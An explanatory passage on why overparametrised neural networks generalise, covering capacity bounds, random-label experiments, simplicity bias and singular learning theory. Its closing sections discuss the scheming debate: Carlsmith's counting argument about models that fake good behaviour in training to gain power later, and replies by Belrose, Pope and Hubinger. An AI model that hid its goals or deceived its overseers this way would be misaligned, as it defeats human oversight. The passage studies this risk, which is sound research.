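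Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, set out the general result. A class with VC dimension d produces at most (en/d)^d patterns of answers on n inputs, once n is at least d. That number grows as a power of n, while the number of possible patterns doubles with each new input. As a result, the largest difference between measured and expected error across the class is of the order of √(d/n) at worst. But for any method that returns a function from the class, some distribution exists on which its expected error exceeds the best in the class by an amount of that same order. No proof can remove this limit without further assumptions about the data.

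*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension of a network built from piecewise linear units such as ReLU, with W parameters in L layers, lies between c·WL·log(W/L) and C·WL·log W, where c and C are constants. The VC dimension therefore grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that a guarantee based on VC dimension requires many more examples than parameters, yet in practice networks with far more parameters than examples often predict well.

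The number of parameters is not always a good guide to capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites the family of sine curves sin(αx), which has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension. A curve that oscillates fast enough can match any labels on suitably placed inputs, but this requires unlimited precision in α. If a computer stores α in 16 bits, the family has at most 65,536 members, and its VC dimension is at most 16.

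A second measure, *Rademacher complexity*, takes account of the inputs that actually occur. Toss a coin for each of n inputs to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with those labels. For functions f with outputs of +1 or −1, the measure is the average of the best agreement over many rounds of tossing:

R = E [ max over f of | (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) | ].

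R is close to 0 if the class cannot fit noise and equals 1 if it can fit any labels. Bartlett and colleagues give a theorem that, for functions with values between 0 and 1, the expected largest gap in the class is at most 2R and at least R/2 minus a term that shrinks as n grows.

Both measures are used to establish *uniform convergence*. A class of functions has this property if, for a large enough sample, measured and expected error are very probably close for every function in the class at once, whatever the distribution. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that a class has this property if and only if its capacity is finite.

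### Networks that memorise random labels

One can also run the coin-tossing in the definition of Rademacher complexity as an experiment on a real network. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did something very close to this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a class drawn at random, then trained several standard networks without changing the training settings. The labels now had nothing to do with the pictures, so a network could fit them only by memorising.

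| Network | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the images with random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2 per cent accuracy on random training labels. When the researchers randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

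Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers of weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each, using only 2n+d weights. The construction places the inputs along a line so that no two coincide, and gives each input a ReLU unit that switches on just before that input's position. One can then set the units' weights in order along the line, making the output correct at each input in turn, because units further along have not yet switched on. For the 50,000 training images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, about 102,000 weights would be enough. The small Inception network has 1,649,402 parameters.

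These results make capacity-based bounds vacuous for such networks. A network that can fit random labels has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, and the gap between two error rates can never exceed 1. A bound that depends only on the class, the images and the sample size has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels the gap was about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large, even though the gap for the small Inception network with true labels was only about 14 points. The bound is correct in both cases, but we can't use it to distinguish a network that has learned to recognise ships from one that has memorised noise. The bound from counting functions is even weaker. If each parameter has 32 bits, the finite-class formula requires 3.7 billion images to guarantee an error below 1 per cent.

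Developers often discourage memorising with techniques such as penalising large weights or randomly cropping the images. These techniques did not explain the difference, because the small Inception network scored 89 per cent on the test with both and still scored 86 per cent without either.

Wilson disputes the conclusion in the paper's title. He reports that a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, also fits altered CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still predicts reasonably well on new images. He concludes that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity are the wrong tools, and that decades-old weighted bounds can describe this behavior.

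### Uniform convergence over fewer functions

One could defend the capacity approach by arguing that training reaches only a small part of the function class, and that theorists should measure the capacity of that part. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random labels count against the simplest version of this defence, because the training procedure itself found the functions that fitted them. But training on true labels might still reach only a much smaller set of functions.

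In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) examined generalization bounds that depend on the size of the trained weights and their distance from the starting values, not on the number of parameters alone. They trained a five-layer network on growing numbers of handwritten digits, adjusting the weights after each example. With ten times as many examples, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds grew by a factor of nearly 5 because the weights moved further from their starting values. The problem was less severe when the network processed examples in larger batches.

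They then proved a more general result for some constructed learning problems, including one with a linear classifier and one with a wide ReLU network. In these problems, training always produces a function with a small expected error, say at most 1 per cent. They discarded every function that training never produces and applied uniform convergence only to the rest. Even then, the best guarantee allowed a gap of at least 99 percentage points between training error and expected error.

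This is possible because uniform convergence requires every function in the set to do about as well on the sample as it does in general. In the constructed problems, for a non-negligible share of samples, the set contains a function that is right almost everywhere but wrong on nearly all of that sample. This function might come from training on a different sample. The guarantee has to cover it even though training on this sample would not produce it.

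The theorem concerns problems that the researchers designed, and they note that uniform convergence may still work for training with an explicit penalty on the weights. It therefore doesn't show that the method fails for any particular commercial model, but it does show that shrinking the class of functions won't always make the method work. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains how this fits with the classical theory. Uniform convergence is necessary for learning to succeed on every distribution, but it may not be able to explain why one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

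### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems seem to prove, from the number of possible functions, that learning can't work. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. With n possible inputs and k possible labels, there are kⁿ possible target functions. After a learner has seen the labels of m inputs, exactly k^(n−m) functions still fit. At any unseen input, each of the k labels is given by exactly k^(n−m−1) of them.

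The learner has the same data whichever of these functions is the target, so it makes the same guess, which is right for exactly 1/k of them. This proves the theorem that, for any learner and any fixed set of training inputs, accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over all kⁿ targets with equal weight, is exactly 1/k. For yes-or-no problems the average is 50 per cent, a result that *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) credits to David Wolpert's 1996 work. A learner that scores above 50 per cent on some of these targets must score below it on others.

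Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Someone observes that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations. Most people would guess that the function always returns its input, so it gives 0 for 0. But x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), taking the remainder after division by 19, also fits and gives 9 for 0. Limiting the capacity of the class does not decide between these two functions, because each belongs to a family of only 361. A small family keeps measured and expected error close together, but someone still has to choose a family that contains a good function.

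The dispute is about the equal weights. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an introduction to the field, describes the averaging as a uniform prior, under which all possibilities are equally likely, and says that learning is then impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the theorem matters in practice only if real problems are distributed uniformly. Under equal weights, nearly every target is a table of random answers. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of n-bit tables can be printed by a program at least k bits shorter than the table. For the seven-bit functions, fewer than one table in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The true labels of photographs of ships and cats are not random in this way. If they were, the networks of Zhang and colleagues would have scored 10 per cent on them too.

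Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) makes the point without weighting all target functions equally. He writes a learner's performance as an inner product of two lists of numbers, each with one entry for every target function. Roughly, one list reflects how often each target occurs, and the other reflects how well the learner is suited to it. The learner performs well when the two lists are large in the same places, but the mathematics does not guarantee that they will be.

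Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to the question of whether past successes can show which preferences work. They treat each past problem as a single observation and the next problem as an unseen input. Without some prior preference, past problems then provide no information about the next one. They conclude that any learner that predicts anything starts with a bias that did not come from data. This is Goodman's problem applied to learning problems instead of emeralds.

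Sterkenburg and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald, accept that every learner needs a bias suited to its subject but argue that general guarantees are still possible. The finite-class bound, for example, holds for every target and every distribution, because it guarantees only that a function's error on a large enough sample is a reasonable estimate of its expected error. If the target is random noise, a learner with a small class will also do badly on its training data, so the failure will be visible.

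A held-out test has the same advantage. If real labels were random, a finished network's test error would be near 50 per cent. One could defeat the test by generating random functions until one passed. For the die-rolling examiner, whose 64 rolls cover about 50 different inputs, this would take around 2⁵⁰ attempts, and the bound would then need a term for that many candidates.

### From the class to the trained network

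The large number of functions a network can represent does limit what a sample can guarantee. If a class of functions can produce every pattern of answers on a set of inputs, a learner that treats all the functions fitting its data alike will do no better than chance on the inputs in that set it has not seen. And any learner that draws on a high-capacity class will need more than a modest sample for some distributions.

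A network that can represent a very large number of functions may still have learned well. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a guarantee that holds on every distribution requires limited capacity, but a learner can succeed without one if its inductive bias suits the problem.

If a function were picked at random from all those that fit the 50,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 training images, its probability of classifying at least 85 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly would be less than one in 10⁶⁷⁰⁰. The small Inception network reached that accuracy with its explicit safeguards against memorising switched off, even though it could also represent functions that fitted random labels. Its training must have been far more likely to produce some functions than others, but counting the functions the network can represent cannot identify which.

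## Inductive bias: which functions training tends to find

Researchers can measure which functions an untrained network is most likely to compute. They draw all its parameters at random, record the function it computes, and repeat this many times. The *prior over functions*, P(f), is the probability that a random draw of the parameters produces the function f.

Mingard and colleagues measured this prior for the seven-bit network with ten layers of 40 units, using 10⁸ draws. If all 2¹²⁸ functions had been equally probable, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in 10²². Some functions came up repeatedly, and these were simple.

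To give "simple" a number, they wrote each function's 128 answers in a fixed order as a string of zeros and ones. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Because no procedure can compute this length in general, the researchers used a stand-in from the family of methods behind file compression, the Lempel-Ziv measure. It gives a low score to a string that repeats a few patterns and a high score to a typical run of coin tosses. An earlier study by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had found that the prior follows the rule

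P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b),

where K(f) is the complexity score and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. The rule sets an approximate ceiling. A complex function cannot be common, although a simple one may be rare. If a is 1, the ceiling halves with each extra bit of complexity. For networks built from ReLU units, the prior hardly depends on the distribution from which the researchers draw the parameters.

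### Three learners and 64 examples

A preference for simple functions might accompany good predictions without causing them. To find out, Mingard and colleagues needed to change the preference while keeping the network's design the same. They could do this with tanh networks, whose preference for simplicity weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out. The tanh network's prior resembles that of a ReLU network when the weights have a standard deviation of 1, but its preference for simplicity is much weaker when the standard deviation is 8.

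They trained each version on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64. They used targets of varying complexity and 1,000 random starts. They trained with a variant of *stochastic gradient descent*, which repeatedly measures the error on a few examples and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. For comparison, they added an unbiased learner that picks at random from the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data.

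| Learner | Simple targets | Very complex targets | Functions it usually finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | No better than chance | No better than chance | Complex |
| Weakly biased network | Much worse than the strongly biased one | Poor | More complex than the target |
| Strongly biased network | Best of the three | Poor | Simpler than the target |

The three would do equally badly on average over all possible targets, by the no-free-lunch theorem. The strongly biased network does better here only because the target is simple.

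The prior also predicts what training will find. For m training examples, Bayes' rule gives approximately

P(f | data) ∝ P(f) · (1 − ε(f))^m,

where ε(f) is the share of all inputs on which f disagrees with the target. The second factor is the chance that f gets m random examples right. Mingard and colleagues grouped functions by complexity and multiplied the two factors, taking the first from random networks that had never been trained. The result matched the main features of what the trained networks found, for both versions and for several targets and sample sizes. Much of the bias in this small system is therefore present before training begins.

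### Why a preference of 10²⁵ to one was too weak

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Each has a probability of about 2^(−aK), so the total probability of drawing a function of complexity K is about 2^K · 2^(−aK), or 2^((1−a)K). If a is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity for the strongly biased network.

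If a is one half, the two effects don't cancel. There are about a million times as many functions with 20 more bits of complexity, and each is only about a thousand times less probable, so as a group they are about a thousand times as likely.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that the weakly biased network gave each of the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. But the average is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3×10⁻³⁹, so each of these functions still had a probability of only about 3×10⁻¹⁴. To come up once in a hundred draws, a function would need about 3×10³⁶ times the average probability.

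Fitting 64 training labels rules out all but about one in 2⁶⁴ of the functions whose outputs resemble coin tosses. By Bayes' rule, the target function is then more probable than all the remaining ones combined only if its prior probability is well above 2⁻⁶⁴, which is about 2×10¹⁹ times the average function's. The very simplest functions would meet this condition, but prior probability falls as complexity rises, and gradient descent did not make up for the drop.

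To connect this with capacity, the researchers ran another experiment in which they trained on 100 inputs and discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit, the unbiased learner's error rose linearly, much as the finite-class formula predicts when the logarithm of the number of functions grows. The strongly biased network's error barely changed once the limit was above the target's complexity, because allowing more complex functions harms a learner only if it is likely to choose them.

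Mingard and colleagues saw similar patterns in larger networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. More widely spread starting weights again led to more errors on new images. They could not calculate how well functions of each complexity fit the data for these networks, so the image results resemble the seven-bit results but do not test the full calculation.

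### Preferring some functions without excluding the rest

The older remedy for overfitting is to exclude complex functions from the class. Wilson recommends a *soft inductive bias* instead, which keeps every function available but makes some of them more costly to use. For his high-order polynomial, w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, the learner minimises

loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1.

The weight γʲ grows with the order j, so the learner uses high-order terms only where they improve the fit by more than they add to the penalty.

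Suppose γ is 2 and the data are four points at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, all with y = 1. The flat line y = 1 fits them with a penalty of 1. The curve y = 1 + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) also passes through all four points, but its penalty is 861. The learner therefore chooses the line, which predicts 1 at x = 4, where the curve predicts 25. If later data bend away from the line, the learner can still use the higher-order terms, which a learner restricted to straight lines could not do.

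Wilson compared three polynomials on three problems with training sets of different sizes: one of order 2, one of order 15, and one of order 15 with the increasing penalty. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two in every case. A penalised polynomial of order 150 fit structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise perfectly, much like the networks that memorised random labels.

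The same distinction applies to network designs. A convolutional network processes every part of an image with the same small set of weights, which builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Vision transformers don't have this assumption built in, but Wilson cites a 2023 study by Gruver and colleagues in which trained vision transformers could respond to shifted images even more consistently than convolutional networks did. So a network can learn a regularity from data even when its designers did not build it in.

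The preference in Wilson's polynomial comes from a penalty written into the loss. Zhang and colleagues trained networks that predicted well without any explicit penalty, so the preference in those networks must have another source.

### Architecture or gradient descent

This bias may come from the architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and connections. If functions that predict well occupy most of the parameter space that fits the data, almost any method of finding a fit will probably find one of them. Researchers call this the *volume hypothesis*. The bias could also come from gradient descent, which might favour functions that predict well even if they occupy little of that space.

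In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis with a method they call guess-and-check, which draws every parameter at random and starts again unless the network classifies all the training examples correctly. The method never adjusts a parameter, so it cannot move towards any particular kind of solution. In slides on the work, the researchers describe training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes and a network with more than 10,000 parameters. Some settings of those parameters fit every training image but misclassify all 10,000 test images. Even so, networks found by guess-and-check predicted about as well as those trained by gradient descent when the researchers compared networks with similar training loss, after rescaling the weights.

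The training sets had to be tiny. If a random network labels images no better than coin flips would, it fits 16 labels about once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels about once in four billion. Guess-and-check would be infeasible on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Chiang and colleagues leave open whether their finding holds for large data sets.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison by Chiang and colleagues, who had drawn the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights of that size make a network's outputs so large that the loss nearly vanishes as soon as the network labels the data correctly, and gradient descent then almost stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 networks for each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

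| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, weights starting between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Changing the scale of the weights had no effect on guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer of ReLU units by a positive constant leaves the classification unchanged, but it had a large effect on gradient descent.

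This result partly supports both sides. Random networks that fit 16 images scored far above the 50 per cent expected from chance, without gradient descent. But properly initialised gradient descent cut the remaining error from 17.2 to 3.7 per cent, so the best functions occupied only a small part of the space that fitted the data. Making the networks wider helped gradient descent but had little effect on guess-and-check. Making them deeper harmed both in similar ways, which Peleg and Hein attribute to the architecture.

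*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler problem that allows proofs, in which a network reconstructs a hidden table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. The network represented the table as a product of weight matrices. In the experiments, the table had 25 entries, every row was a multiple of the same row, and the learner was given 15 sums.

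They proved that as the matrices become wider, guess-and-check eventually does no better than drawing one random network and ignoring the data. The entries of a product of very wide random matrices behave like independent random numbers, so the observed sums carry no information about the rest of the table. The class of all seven-bit functions has the same problem. Greater depth has the opposite effect in the linear case they analysed. A product of many random matrices tends towards a table whose rows are all multiples of one row, which is the right kind of table here. The chance that guess-and-check fails therefore falls in proportion to one over the depth.

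An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small starting weights recovers such tables in a two-layer linear network of any width. Alexander and colleagues conclude that in some cases good generalisation provably requires gradient descent. Their theorem about width covers activation functions with f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh, but not ReLU.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for ReLU networks. They consider a network of width W and depth D whose parameters someone draws uniformly from all those that fit n training examples. Suppose a smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true function. Then with high probability the large network's error rate is at most of the order of

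w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out logarithms and some constants. The reason is that the large network can contain the small one in very many ways. Only the connections leading into the small network's units need particular values, and the other units can do almost anything as long as the small network ignores them. A complicated function needs particular values for many more parameters, so it occupies a much smaller volume.

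If a small network of width w = 10 and depth d = 3 is contained in a large one of width W = 1,000 and depth D = 30, the product w·d·W·D is 900,000. The VC dimension of the large network grows at least in proportion to its 30 million parameters times its 30 layers, or 900 million. The new guarantee therefore needs roughly a thousandth as many examples as one based on VC dimension, although constants could change that figure considerably.

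The guarantee still weakens as the width W grows, which is consistent with the finding that width can harm guess-and-check. A small share of wrong labels can also make it uninformative. If a fixed share ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound is of order W·ε, so at a width of 1,000 it is informative only when fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong. The theorem also assumes that a small network can approximate the true function, which is an assumption about the world that no architecture can guarantee.

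Evidence from practical training methods is also mixed on how much the choice of method matters. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports that one image network generalised far better than a linear model with all 13 training methods tested, two of which used no gradients. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with a method that uses the curvature of the loss, and finds that the choice "profoundly affects the nature of the resulting solutions". The architecture may explain why large networks generalise at all, while the training method affects which of the good functions they reach and how good it is. Mingard and colleagues allow for this, and expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that the training method adds.

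### How many parameters count

In 1995 the statistician Leo Breiman included "What is the effective number of parameters?" in a list of unanswered questions about neural networks. (Mingard and colleagues reprint the list in the supplement to their study.) In singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, the answer comes from measuring volume.

Let V(ε) be the volume of parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls approximately as ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where λ is called the *learning coefficient*. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, each of which affects the output in its own way, λ is d/2, so 2λ can be treated as the effective number of parameters. A comment on beren's blog essay *thoughts on loss landscapes and why deep learning works* calls this scaling the core of the theory.

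The smallest possible two-layer network is f(x) = abx, with a and b between −1 and 1. If the right output is always zero and the loss is (ab)², every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 has zero loss, so the best settings form a cross. In a model with loss a² + b², only the point a = b = 0 has zero loss.

| Loss below | Share of settings, loss (ab)² | Share of settings, loss a² + b² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 5.6% | 0.008% |
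| 10⁻⁶ | 0.8% | 0.00008% |

If the loss must be 100 times smaller, the network's share shrinks by a factor of only about 7, while the other model's shrinks by a factor of 100. As ε tends to zero, λ is 1/2 for the network and 1 for the other model, so the network behaves as if it had one parameter, although both have two.

Watanabe showed that for a Bayesian learner, which weights parameter settings by prior probability and fit to the data, the expected excess loss on new data is about λ/n when n is large. A network with a billion parameters and a learning coefficient λ of one million would therefore learn from data about as efficiently as an ordinary model with two million parameters. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, argues on these grounds that models with more parameters than data are not really overparametrised.

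The learning coefficient depends on the solution as well as the architecture, so a network can have a low effective parameter count near a simple function and a high one near a complicated one. This explains how a very large class of functions can behave like a small one. But Watanabe's result is about Bayesian learners. It applies to networks trained by gradient descent only if gradient descent and Bayesian learning favour similar regions of parameter space, and the guess-and-check experiments leave that in doubt.

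### Evidence from transformers

Current language models use a design called the transformer, which differs considerably from the networks in most of these experiments. Researchers often describe the transformer's bias in terms of *sensitivity*, the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped alone. The parity function, which outputs whether the number of ones is odd or even, has the highest possible sensitivity because every flip changes the answer. A function that ignores most of its input has low sensitivity.

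*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews several findings that suggest language models are biased towards simple functions. Common language-processing models favour functions with low sensitivity. Transformers have a stronger bias towards simple functions than LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Models similar to BERT, an early transformer for text, learn simple functions first. Another study found that transformers learn the shortest program that fits the data in RASP, a small programming language whose operations resemble the steps of a transformer.

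*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) considers functions for which every input has at least one bit whose flip changes the output. It proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random parameters has probability zero of computing such a function. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so a Bayesian learner with this prior would never find one, whatever the data.

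One function of this kind is FIRST, which returns the first bit of its input. The theory predicts that transformers should not be able to learn it, but in experiments they learned it at practical input lengths. So a theorem about random parameters and very long inputs can be a poor guide to what a trained model of ordinary size learns.

The preference for simple functions can also lead transformers away from the right function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes experiments with noise in the input bits, where the function that scored best on noisy validation data differed from the true function. Transformers generally moved towards the best-scoring function, and only some models came much closer to the true one. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites recent work in which the simplicity bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy data sets that transformers failed to learn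 from.

### What counts as simple

In Goodman's puzzle, which rule looks simpler depends on the vocabulary. Similarly, a network's architecture and training method affect which functions are simple for it, and these may not be the ones that people can describe simply. "Return the first bit" is a very short instruction, but according to the theory, random transformers never compute it. Parity can be described in one sentence, but it is hard for transformers to learn. The seven-bit complexity scores also depend on the order in which the researchers listed the 128 inputs, although they report similar results with other measures.

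Developers can change which functions training tends to find, sometimes without intending to. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) finds that the preference for simple functions depends on design choices, especially the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. The preference works very well on average but can hurt performance on some tasks. Because it varies with design, a measurement made on one design may not apply to another.

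Large models are also harder to study. A researcher can write down and compress all 128 outputs of a seven-bit function, but nobody can list a language model's outputs, draw enough random language models to estimate P(f), or run guess-and-check on trillions of tokens. The evidence that large models favour simple functions comes from tests on chosen tasks. It supports a general tendency but gives no probability for any particular function, and it cannot establish whether a harmful goal would be simple in the relevant sense.

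The preference for simple functions sometimes produces shortcuts where researchers can measure it. Suppose every ship in a training set is on blue water and every lorry on a grey road. A network that checks the colour at the bottom of the picture will fit all the labels, and colour is easier to compute than shape. In the seven-bit experiments, the strongly biased network most often learned a function simpler than the target, leaving out some of the target's detail.

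The same thing can happen to a rare exception. Suppose the true seven-bit function is a simple rule with one exception, which is not among the 64 training inputs. Suppose also that P(f) is exactly proportional to 2^(−K) and that specifying an exception takes seven bits, enough to pick out one input from 128. Each function with one exception is then 1/128 as probable as the plain rule. Sixty-four of these functions fit the training data, so together they are half as probable as the plain rule. If we consider only these 64 functions and the plain rule, the network learns the plain rule with probability 2/3 and the true function with probability 1/192, or about 0.5 per cent. It will be wrong on at most two of the 128 inputs, but it will almost certainly miss the exception.

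## Counting arguments about harmful goals

A rare exception that training misses may do no harm, but many AI safety researchers worry about a model that has a harmful goal and behaves well in training so that it can gain the power to pursue that goal later. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer and asks how likely ordinary training methods are to produce one.

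One of the main reasons for expecting schemers is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, gives the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from that space will probably give an X. Carlsmith's version has four steps:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward in training.
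2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because earning high reward now is a useful step towards nearly all of them.
3. So, in a sense, more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument, but he puts more trust in a looser version, the hazy counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that this reasoning is "not especially principled".

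Carlsmith's own estimate, which he describes as a rough stab, is a subjective probability of about 25 per cent that a model performs well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs. The estimate is for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, is somewhat more capable than a human and was trained with standard methods on varied real-world tasks that take a long time to complete. He thinks the risk is higher for more powerful models.

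### The same argument applied to addition

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. In the parody, a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while a network that memorises its training data can do almost anything on other inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that memorise, and we should expect training to produce one.

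Belrose and Pope count the possible functions for an experiment in which a network learned to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions from pairs to sums. The training set had 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all of them. The share of these that get more than half of the other pairs right was too small for the software Belrose and Pope tried to calculate. Using logarithms, it is roughly one in 10^185,000,000. Yet the trained networks generalised to new sums.

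The networks could also have learned functions that fit the training data but fail on new data. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded image classifiers for doing badly on images outside their training set. The resulting networks classified the training images almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. The same kind of network scored 98.5 per cent after ordinary training. The bad solutions were often close to the good one in parameter space, but ordinary training did not lead to any of them.

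Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In one paradox they mention, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Half of the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres if all side lengths are equally probable, but only an eighth do if all volumes are equally probable. A count of possible goals has the same problem, because "help people" can be counted as one goal or as a million slightly different ones.

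Carlsmith replied that a count can be informative even if nobody thinks the outcome is drawn uniformly at random. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, it is reasonable to take seriously that Bob ate at a Chinese one, even though he did not choose at random. The example works partly because restaurants need customers, so their numbers reflect what people in the town like to eat. The number of possible goals would be informative in this way only if it were connected to which goals training tends to produce.

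The parody defeats the strict argument if that argument gives every function equal weight, but it is less effective against the worry behind it. We can tell from held-out tests that networks usually don't just memorise, since a network that did would fail them. A capable schemer would pass, so passing is not evidence against scheming in the way it is against memorising.

Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Carlsmith's figure of 25 per cent assumes a capable model that already pursues goals, so the two are not directly comparable. Rejecting a bad argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it, so a probability as low as 0.1 per cent needs positive evidence that training does not produce schemers.

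### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made counting arguments of his own, objected that the parody counts the wrong things. He gave the example of data points on a straight line. Many programs compute the line, because anyone can take the shortest one and add comments or other text that has no effect. In his view, the mistake is to count only one way to compute the line, and so conclude that a learner should memorise the points because there are a huge number of ways to do that and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

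Another commenter on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gave a version in which a network has one megabyte of memory, or eight million bits. If a table of the training data fills half of the memory, the other half can contain anything, so 2^4,000,000 possible networks contain the table. If a 1,000-byte program computes the right answers instead, it leaves 7,992,000 bits free, so 2^7,992,000 networks contain the program, which is 2^3,992,000 times as many.

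If a function needs k bits of memory to have particular values and the rest can be anything, its share of all memory settings is 2^(−k). Counting settings therefore favours functions with short descriptions, and it correctly predicts that networks generalise. Madhow and Wang's theorem about ReLU networks relies on a similar count of parameter settings.

Belrose answered that this is no longer indifference, because it assumes short programs are more likely. She thinks the right weights come from the distribution developers use to set a network's starting parameters, and she would not call the result a counting argument. Hubinger accepted counting over real parameters in principle, but did not think anyone understood the parameter space well enough to do it. He also said in the comments on the essay that he had no airtight mathematical argument that deception is likely in neural networks.

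By this stage the two sides agreed that weighting all functions equally gives the wrong answer, but they still disagreed about whether better weights would favour schemers.

### Whether a goal is a separate part

Carlsmith notes that some discussions of schemers treat a model as having a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. If models were built like that, one could change a model's goal without changing its abilities, so counting goals might make more sense than counting functions.

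Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces such a design. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separately trained parts, and an engine that could serve any goal would have to retain a lot of information that its current goal doesn't need. They see a goal as a convenient description of patterns in behaviour. On this view, we should predict a model's goals from the behaviour in its training data, and there is no separate list of goals to count.

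This makes a perfectly clean slot unlikely, but a partial separation may be enough for the counting argument. Current assistants write code, plan holidays or play the villain in a story depending on their instructions, so they can already use many of the same abilities for different ends. How far a model's own lasting goal could be swapped in the same way is an empirical question.

### The dispute over a 2025 book

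The argument came up again with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book's website gives this reason why an AI would steer towards anything other than what its developers trained it to do: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

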